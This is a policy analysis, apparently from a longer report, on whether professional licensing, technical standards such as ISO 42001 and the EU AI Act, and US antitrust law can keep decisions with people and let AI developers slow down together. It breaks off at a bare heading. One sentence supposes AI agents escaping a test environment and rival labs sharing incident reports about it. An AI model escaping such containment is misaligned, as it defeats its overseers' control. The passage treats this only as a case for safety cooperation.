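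Much therefore depends on whether a public body is ready to take over the voluntary rules. NIH was already funding the research when the scientists met at Asilomar, and it wanted guidelines it could apply. The Environmental Protection Agency, however, used the utilities' plan as a reason to do nothing. An AI agreement would be less likely to delay legislation if it expired on a fixed date unless the government had adopted or replaced its terms. Companies that preferred the voluntary version would then have to keep showing that it worked.

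## Professional duties and technical standards that reserve decisions for people

The chemical and nuclear programs put duties on companies. Lawyers, doctors and pilots have personal duties, and they can lose the license they need to work for any employer if they commit a serious violation. They may therefore keep to those duties in situations where a company would break its promise.

Suppose a law firm drafts its briefs with AI, and a partner tells a junior lawyer to file one without reading it. Checking the brief would take two hours and cost the firm $600. If a court finds invented cases in it and suspends the lawyer for six months, a lawyer who earns $150,000 a year loses $75,000. Even a lawyer who could keep the whole $600 should refuse if the chance of suspension is above 0.8 percent, and a junior lawyer keeps none of it. The partner can fire anyone who refuses, but the replacement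 must also have a law license and would risk losing it. By contrast, if a loan officer refuses an order, the lender can hire anyone as a replacement, or no one.

A profession that reserves work for its members also protects their income, which is one reason US courts have applied antitrust law to professions and standards bodies.

### Lawyers and AI-written filings

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and the supervision of others among the opinion's main themes. According to the text quoted in Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2026), a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate the duty of competence. How much checking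 is needed depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, lawyers also should not leave legal advice or negotiation to AI alone, so it limits what AI may decide as well as how lawyers use its output.

State supreme courts adopt the rules of conduct for lawyers and punish violations, and judges can fine a lawyer for a false filing. The American Bar Association can't suspend lawyers, and its opinion is only advice on how to read those rules.

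In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked for copies of the cases, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other case law. That court imposed a $7,500 penalty, and the lawyer had paid none of it by the disciplinary hearing in March. A suspension bars even a lawyer who ignores fines from practicing. But this lawyer had also neglected several clients, so the AI errors alone would probably have brought a lighter punishment.

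The duty also follows a person from one workplace to the next. A federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months from June 13, 2026, for filing a brief with AI-invented content and making false statements about using AI. Two days later, disciplinary counsel asked the immigration courts' appeal board to suspend the lawyer there too. The lawyer proposed disclosure or verification requirements instead. Mullane (2026), writing for the board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, rejected this because the board's regulations presume that a suspension in one federal court carries over.

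Dishonesty played a part in both cases, as it did in Ontario, where a tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) reports that this may be Canada's first suspension based partly on AI use. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026), however, describes a ban for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted filings. A lawyer who fails to check once and admits it can expect a much smaller penalty. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The leniency is understandable, but it tolerates nominal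 oversight by lawyers who sign whatever a distant colleague sends them.

Courts find these violations because an opponent reads every brief and gains by exposing mistakes. The city of Cleveland reported the fake cases about two weeks after the lawyer filed them. But if a lawyer has confirmed that every case exists, an opponent can't tell whether the lawyer left the whole argument to AI. As models invent fewer cases, courts will have fewer chances to discover which lawyers don't read what they file.

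The pressure on lawyers to sign AI output without reading it depends partly on how clients pay. Under Opinion 512, lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they spend reviewing the output, but not for the hours AI saved them. They are therefore paid to review, whereas a lawyer on a flat fee earns more per hour by signing quickly.

### Medical decisions and insurers' denials

No opposing party reads the files behind an insurer's denials. Patients can appeal, but they appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in the federal insurance marketplace in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. Several states have therefore passed laws requiring a person to make these decisions.

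Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A Texas law from the same year forbids companies that review treatment requests from letting an automated system make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to personally review each denial that depends on medical judgment, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. It is aimed at the practice of signing denials in bulk, which ProPublica described at Cigna.

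All three laws let insurers approve care automatically, so doctors have to review only proposed denials. State insurance and health plan regulators enforce the laws, and a doctor who signs denials without judging each case could also have to answer to a medical board. But none of the laws limits how many denials a doctor may sign in an hour, so regulators would have to prove what the doctor was thinking. Federal law also prevents states from regulating the health plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through an employer.

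Employers can pressure reviewers without taking the decision away from them. In 2023 STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool guided care but did not decide coverage. If the report is right, employees could still formally disagree with the algorithm but risked their jobs by doing so.

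Professional norms and malpractice law, more than any statute, determine how carefully a treating doctor must check an AI's reading of a scan. Prescribing legally requires a license, but a state can make exceptions. In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor, once doctors had checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

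### Two pilots in the cockpit

Aviation has the firmest rule of the three. EU law requires two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in most other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would accept this only with measures that ensure "an equivalent or higher level of safety". Those who want to remove a person therefore have to prove beforehand that it is safe, whereas a lender can stop having people review loans without proving anything first.

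*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed flying with one pilot at the controls for EASA, using interviews, a large survey and two flight simulator experiments. It concluded that manufacturers could not yet show this to be as safe as flying with two pilots in every situation. A second pilot notices that a colleague is incapacitated in about 90 seconds on average, and the available sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. A pilot who has just woken may not think clearly for up to 35 minutes. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because a solo period would last 120 to 150 minutes and healthy pilots need a break about every two hours.

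The manufacturers had not shared details of the systems meant to solve these problems, and at least one experiment had few participants, so the study doesn't settle whether flying with one pilot would be more dangerous once those systems exist. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it goes further. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can't replace a pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it can cite EASA's study in support.

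Rutten and colleagues found that airlines would also save little money by letting one pilot sleep unless regulators extended the hours a crew may work, and they saw no sign of such an extension. The limit on working hours thus reduces airlines' incentive to oppose the two-pilot rule. An agreement on AI could use the same method, for example by pairing a rule requiring human approval with a cap on how many cases each reviewer may handle.

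### AI engineers have codes but no license

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, asks its members to avoid harm and to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, and tells them they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders ignore a danger. The IEEE, a society of electrical and computer engineers, requires members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Neither society's code requires that a person, rather than an AI, make any particular decision. The worst penalty for breaking either code is expulsion, and an engineer can work at any frontier developer without being a member of either society.

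| Decision or work | Basis of the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice and court filings | Conduct rules with legal force; Opinion 512 only interprets them | Courts and bar authorities |
| Denying insured care | State statutes | Insurance and health plan regulators |
| Checking AI in treatment | Mostly professional norms and malpractice law | Medical boards and courts |
| Flying an airliner | Aviation law | Aviation regulators |
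| Building frontier AI | Voluntary codes | ACM and IEEE, for members only |

Attempts to license software engineers have failed before. US licensing boards introduced an exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in its first five sittings. Few people had a reason to take it, because hardly any work was legally reserved for those who passed. A license for AI engineers would have the same problem unless the law required a licensed person to approve a specific decision, such as starting a large training run.

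The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to assigning such decisions. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power. But the developer chooses these people and can replace them, and no licensing requirement would make a successor equally cautious.

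### Statements by staff

AI company employees have no license to protect them, but they can act together, as they did in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, their statement on the pressure against slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Employees face a similar one among themselves, since an engineer who refuses a task alone may lose a well-paid job while a colleague does the work anyway.

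The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao. On the day it was published, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. By August 2 the list had grown to 1,324, according to Willison (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. The signatories also didn't threaten to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They could do so without giving anything up.

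A week later, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. An earlier letter had made a more direct demand, with nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still made its agreement with the Department of Defense, though it said the agreement preserved limits like Anthropic's.

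A threat to leave together can be far more powerful. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was reinstated within five days. The employees were defending their chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him, so the episode is evidence of their power, not their caution. That power may be shrinking, because a company loses less when its engineers leave if its AI can do more of the work. Nolan reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code the company added to its own codebase.

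### Whether resignations restrain a company

Several employees have left individually. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow.

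A resignation can restrain a company by depriving it of hard-to-replace skills, making recruitment harder, or revealing something new to outsiders. The main drawback, as the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses those who would have been its most effective internal critics.

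Suppose ten employees would learn of a secret breach, and each would have a 10 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 65 percent. If eight of them resign over other matters before learning of the breach, the chance falls to 19 percent. The company may also replace them with people who worry less, so its next decision about a risky test could be less careful even if the public is better informed.

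Where employees go when they leave a developer also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and created another competitor. An employee who joins an outside evaluator or a regulator adds to the small number of people now able to check the developers.

Bengio's advice therefore seems best for people whose work mainly makes models more capable and who have little influence over how the company uses them. Someone who can block a release or report a breach gives up more by leaving. No one has published figures on whether the companies became more or less careful after the autumn's departures, and two resignations would be too few to tell. An employee could make the threat of resigning more effective by stating in advance, with colleagues, what would make them all resign, because the company would then know what to avoid.

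### How a technical standard binds a company

A technical standard applies to a firm regardless of who works there. It is usually voluntary, but others can make a firm follow it. If a bank buys lending software only from suppliers that meet a standard, suppliers must comply or lose the sale. A company may also need certification to enter a market, and an insurer can refuse to cover uncertified systems.

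Courts can also use a standard as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done. If a lender ignored a widely used standard on human review and wrongly refused thousands of loans, the applicants' lawyers could cite that standard against it. But a company that follows common practice can still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tug companies didn't supply them either. Some laws also directly reward companies for following a standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defense to certain companies that follow a recognized risk framework and discover a violation through their own review.

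### ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. A certified company must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets these requirements, and Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025.

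The standard largely lets each company decide where it needs human oversight. Its guidance suggests human reviewers with authority to override the AI as one possible measure. A company can leave out a listed control if it justifies the choice in writing. A lender could therefore get a certificate even if no person reviewed its AI's loan refusals, as long as the lender had assessed the risk and documented its reasons. According to ISMS.online's *The EU AI Act August 2026 deadline has been delayed*, many of the standard's requirements match those of the AI Act, including human oversight, but certification doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. This warning is fairly credible because ISMS.online sells compliance software and would have reason to overstate what the standard achieves.

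### Article 14 and the European standards

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess credit or job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. That person should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that such a person needs "a real job".

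For most of the systems it covers, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each decision. A lender could therefore let AI refuse loan applications if a trained officer could reverse the refusals, though EU data protection law separately gives applicants ways to ask for a person's review. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

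The Act states these aims in general terms and relies on harmonized standards to turn them into technical requirements. A developer that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding part of the Act. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that public consultation on the draft ran until August 20, 2026.

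The whole set of standards is late, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 after the European Commission requested it in May 2023. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the delay as one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties the Commission proposed to postpone.

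| Step | Original date | Current date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | One published in October 2026, the rest in development |
| Rules for credit, hiring and other listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's official listing on October 19. The standard covers how a company organizes its work, so a developer can already earn the presumption for its procedures but not for giving people real control. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those frontier developers make.

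### How standards weaken

Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus on a large committee. These causes could explain the delay without bad faith, but a company on the committee that dislikes the law has little reason to hurry, because late standards have already postponed the law.

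Speeding up standards also has drawbacks. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that national members had supported at the consultation stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. The bodies also set up a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts, and the law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus. A loophole that a union or patient group finds during consultation may therefore remain in the published standard.

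Large companies can afford to send people to years of meetings. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European AI committee, while civil society supplied about a tenth. These figures don't prove that companies weakened any particular clause, and companies do have much of the technical knowledge. But outsiders have trouble checking who argued for what. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed that problem in November. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission has proposed faster procedures and more representation for smaller companies. The added representation would broaden the committees, but smaller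 AI firms may dislike paying for human review as much as large ones do.

The standards committee's easiest compromise is to require documents, because members who disagree about how good a human reviewer must be can still agree that a company should write an oversight plan. The evidence on whether such standards work is mixed. Outside certification of management systems had no discernible effect on emissions in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, but *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) found that US factories certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001 polluted less than they otherwise would have. Those factories also had to report their emissions to the government, so anyone could check whether certification was reducing them. No comparable public data exist on how often human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes.

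For most high-risk uses, including credit, the AI Act lets developers assess their own compliance, so a system may go on sale without any outsider having examined its documents. A standard could instead require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors and to stop the system within a set time. Lenders whose officers read the files would pass at little extra cost, while those whose officers only click "approve" would have to hire more officers or give them more time. Those lenders' software suppliers might oppose the requirement in the committee that drafts the standard.

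## How US antitrust law judges rivals who restrain AI together

Competitors who write a standard or promise to hold AI back are making an agreement with one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court has to decide whether the companies agreed and, if they did, whether the agreement was unreasonable.

### What counts as an agreement

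Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that acts alone. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause by a single lab raises little concern because it involves no agreement. Anthropic could have canceled its next training run in November instead of delaying it, and a lender can have an officer read every application even if it expects its rivals to do the same.

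Companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas theater chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. It asked them to make other theaters charge a minimum price for later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied, and the government had no direct evidence that they had discussed it. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor took part knowing that the plan depended on the others' cooperation.

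Competitors also often act alike for separate reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said that competing in a neighbor's territory might make money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay out. Plaintiffs now have to include facts in their complaints that make an agreement plausible, not just possible, such as meetings between rivals or a decision that would have hurt a company unless its rivals made it too.

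Public statements can be part of that evidence, especially if they are conditional. A developer that says "We will wait 60 days before each release if our rivals do" comes closer to making an offer than one that only announces its own 60-day wait. According to Felstead, the Anthropic Institute wrote in mid-2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. An offer that nobody accepts does not violate Section 1, but the FTC can challenge it under another statute, as it did in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to explain how a price war with its only rival could end.

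Rivals' public statements may be enough to start an antitrust lawsuit but not to win it. In 2016 a federal judge allowed a suit against four airlines accused of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered, partly by praising "capacity discipline" in public. American later settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million. In another case, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but wanted Delta to go first. Delta introduced the fee within weeks and AirTran followed. An appeals court ruled for both airlines in 2017 because each could have made the decision independently.

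### The per se rule and the rule of reason

The per se rule condemns some kinds of agreement without examining their effects. It covers price fixing and most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead takes limits on output to include limits on developing products as well as on selling them. Once the plaintiffs prove such an agreement, the companies' reasons for making it don't matter. The Department of Justice can also prosecute, and a conviction can bring a fine of $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an executive.

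Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Suppose five lenders agree that an officer must read every application, and some borrowers sue. The borrowers must first show substantial harm to competition, for instance that the five lenders dominate the local market and now charge more or take longer. The lenders must then show a benefit to competition, perhaps that borrowers who could not tell careful lenders from careless ones are now more willing to apply. The borrowers can still win by showing that the lenders could have achieved the same benefit with a milder rule, such as reviewing only refusals or telling applicants whether anyone had read their file. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

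The choice of test often decides the case. The law professor Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had ended 97 percent of recent rule-of-reason cases at the first step, because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. Courts sometimes take a "quick look" instead, presuming harm when it is obvious and asking the defendants to justify the agreement immediately.

Companies can't get the more lenient test by giving their agreement a friendlier name. American Airlines argued that its partnership with JetBlue was a joint venture, but an appeals court looked at the deal's "terms and effects", according to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The trial judge had found that the venture reduced output and brought no competitive benefit. AI developers who called a limit on training a "safety partnership" could expect courts to examine its terms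 and effects too.

### Triple damages

Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and an illegal slowdown makes each subscription worth $1 a month less for a year. The customers lose $240 million, so the defendants owe them $720 million plus their lawyers' fees. The customers can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, minus whatever the others have paid to settle, and that defendant cannot make the others share the cost. A small developer that joined a pact with larger ones would therefore risk paying for the losses of their customers as well as its own.

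The federal government can't remove this risk by deciding not to sue. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions, and private plaintiffs don't either.

### When safety is the reason for the restraint

In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a safety defense of a ban on price competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had imposed the ban on its roughly 69,000 members. LexPlug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* explains that members could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. The society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. Stevens (1978) wrote for the Court in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* that this defense was a "frontal assault on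 the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition and that only Congress could make an exception for dangerous goods and services, so it did not examine whether cheap engineering was more dangerous. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained to fellow engineers that under the ruling each engineer could still refuse to bid, but the society could not forbid its members to bid.

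This case is a serious obstacle to a pacing agreement, because the main argument for pacing is that competition makes AI development dangerous. Experts disagree about how far the ruling extends. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one respondent thinks the ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. Others believe the ordinary rule of reason can deal with genuine safety cooperation. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire the engineer who designed it.

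A 1986 case, *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, is closer to a dispute about human authority. Some dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists argued that nobody could judge a treatment from X-rays alone, so insurers would wrongly refuse to pay for care. The Court rejected the dentists' argument because they assumed that customers with more information would make bad choices. Developers could face the same objection if they agreed to withhold fully automatic agents because customers would trust the agents too much.

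### The carmakers' agreement on pollution technology

The closest precedent for a joint limit on the pace of technology comes from the car industry. Pop History Dig traces it to a 1953 agreement between carmakers to research air pollution together. In 1955 they agreed to share patents. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate but then sued them for "hindering and delaying" pollution-control technology since 1953.

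In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the government accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents for them. The companies replied that joint research was meant to advance the technology. They settled without admitting guilt or paying a fine, and the court entered a consent decree, a settlement it could enforce, on October 29, 1969. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree's two main prohibitions barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

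The carmakers settled, so no court ruled that a joint slowdown of research was illegal, and the settlement bound only them. They had also allegedly held back a safety technology, whereas AI developers would hold back capabilities to give safety research more time. But the government's theory did not depend on which technology the companies held back. The government also treated joint research and shared information as possible ways to avoid competing, which should worry AI developers who plan to pool their safety work.

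Private plaintiffs who sued the carmakers had a harder time. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they conceded they would not try to prove any specific delay, and the judge doubted that their claims had much to do with the purpose of antitrust law. Anyone who sues over slower AI progress will also have to show what the companies would otherwise have built.

### Standards bodies and professional rules

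Courts are more sympathetic to standards, because they can help buyers compare products or make products work together. But competitors can also use standards against one another. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. Hydrolevel sold a rival device that waited briefly before shutting off the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a question about such delays, which the chairman then answered on the society's behalf. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to claim that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

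The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The two men had appeared to speak with its authority, and the Court wanted the society to have a reason to supervise its volunteers. A body that tests AI models would face the same risk if a developer's employee could issue an official-looking opinion on a competitor's model.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the tubes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Indian Head asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic tubes in its electrical code, which many governments adopt as law. Steel producers spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting. The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

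The steel producers said they had in effect been lobbying governments, which antitrust law generally permits even when competitors do it together. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body and many of its members had an economic interest in restricting competition. Indian Head kept its damages award, which was $3.8 million before tripling. The Court accepted that private safety standards can have great benefits if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents biased members from taking over the process. An AI standards committee would therefore be legally safer if outsiders could see who had proposed each clause and no group of competitors could control the vote.

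Courts can also examine professional rules more closely before deciding whether they are illegal. The California Dental Association restricted how its roughly 19,000 members advertised discounts and the quality of their work. The FTC condemned the rules, and an appeals court agreed after a brief analysis known as a "quick look". In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the rules needed closer examination. Patients have trouble judging dentists' claims, so limits on advertising might plausibly protect them from misleading offers and even help competition. The appeals court ruled for the association the following year.

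Unlike the engineers, who had kept customers from comparing prices at all, the dentists could argue that their rule helped customers choose well.

### Four agreements compared

These cases suggest how to rank the antitrust risk of four agreements that AI developers might make. The risk levels are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these agreements.

| Agreement | Likely test | What would increase the risk | Legal risk |
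|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Rule of reason | Adding release dates, prices or research plans | Low |
| Use a common safety test | Rule of reason | Agreeing to withhold any model that fails, or designing the test to exclude a rival | Low to moderate |
| Require human approval for certain agent actions | Rule of reason, perhaps a quick look | Covering harmless actions or leaving customers no choice | Moderate |
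| Cap the pace of training | Per se rule or quick look | Binding limits with penalties | High |

Developers who share reports of dangerous incidents can still build and sell whatever they like. If one company's agents escape from a test environment and it reports how, the others can fix the same weakness sooner, which improves their products. But the carmakers' decree, which restricted exchanges of technical information, is a reason for caution. A report should describe the failure and its remedy without revealing when the next model will be ready. Sharing reports through an outside body that removes commercial details would be safer still.

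A shared test helps customers compare models, and each developer can still decide what to do about a bad result. The antitrust risk rises if developers also promise not to release models that fail. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let the maker of a gas burner sue after a trade association refused to approve the burner and gas companies refused to supply gas for it. Developers of open-weight models might bring a similar suit if no model with public weights could pass the test, especially if cloud companies then refused to host those models.

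An agreement on human approval restricts the product itself. If every developer required a person to approve any agent payment above $10,000, customers could no longer buy an agent that made such payments alone, and they would pay for more human labor. The developers could answer that buyers can't judge how often an agent will make a disastrous payment, and that a reliable approval step makes buyers more willing to use agents. That argument would be stronger for actions that are expensive and hard to reverse than for routine ones. Letting customers turn off the requirement after a clear warning would also help the developers' case, but the agreement would then protect human authority less.

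Lenders might reduce their antitrust risk further by creating a certification mark. Any lender could use the mark if an officer really reviewed its loan refusals, and others could continue as before. Borrowers would gain information and keep their choice of lender. But the mark would attract only lenders that expected to profit from it, and many borrowers might choose a faster or cheaper lender anyway.

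A cap on training comes closest to a classic limit on output, because developers would agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would make them. The developers might avoid the per se rule, since courts usually reserve it for familiar practices. Even then, a court could easily see the harm, and the best-known justification for a cap resembles the argument that failed for the engineers.

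Felstead compares several versions of a pause proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after fixing the problem. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and much higher if all of them sign a binding agreement. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend than a single agreement, but under those contracts one developer's failed test can still stop another developer's work.

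Many of the features that would make an agreement last also expose it to antitrust challenges. A fixed waiting period, an inspector and a penalty help rivals trust one another, but they give plaintiffs clear evidence of an agreement and its terms. For example, a joint 60-day wait before developers use new models for research would be easier to challenge in court than a general promise to slow down.

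### O'Keefe's argument for professional self-regulation

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe proposes that AI engineers, rather than their employers, make the rules through a professional body. An agreement among competitors not to make certain products is usually illegal per se, but some Supreme Court opinions have treated professional rules more leniently. O'Keefe argues that courts might judge a rule against building unsafe AI under the rule of reason if it meets three conditions. A professional body comparable to the American Medical Association must issue it, it must not directly affect price or the level of output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge the professionals' work.

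O'Keefe claims only that a lawyer could plausibly argue against applying the per se rule. O'Keefe does not say that a court would definitely apply the rule of reason, that the agreement would survive that test, or that it would be legal.

The argument works better for rules requiring human approval than for rules limiting the pace of AI development. A professional rule might forbid engineers to build an agent that can make large, irreversible payments without human approval. Customers can't easily inspect an agent's reliability, and the rule doesn't directly set a price or limit how many agents a company sells. A cap on training, whoever issued it, would have trouble meeting the condition on output.

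The condition on market failure is also less helpful for the most serious risks. A customer who knows a model is dangerous may buy it anyway, because most of the harm would fall on other people, and better information would not solve that problem. The engineers' society was also a professional body, so O'Keefe's approach depends on judges seeing the new rule as more like California's advertising rules than like the engineers' ban on bidding.

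The rule would also be hard to enforce, because AI engineers need no license. A developer could ignore it and hire engineers who also ignored it. If developers instead required all their engineers to join the body, a court might treat the rule as an agreement between the developers.

### Buist v. Anthropic

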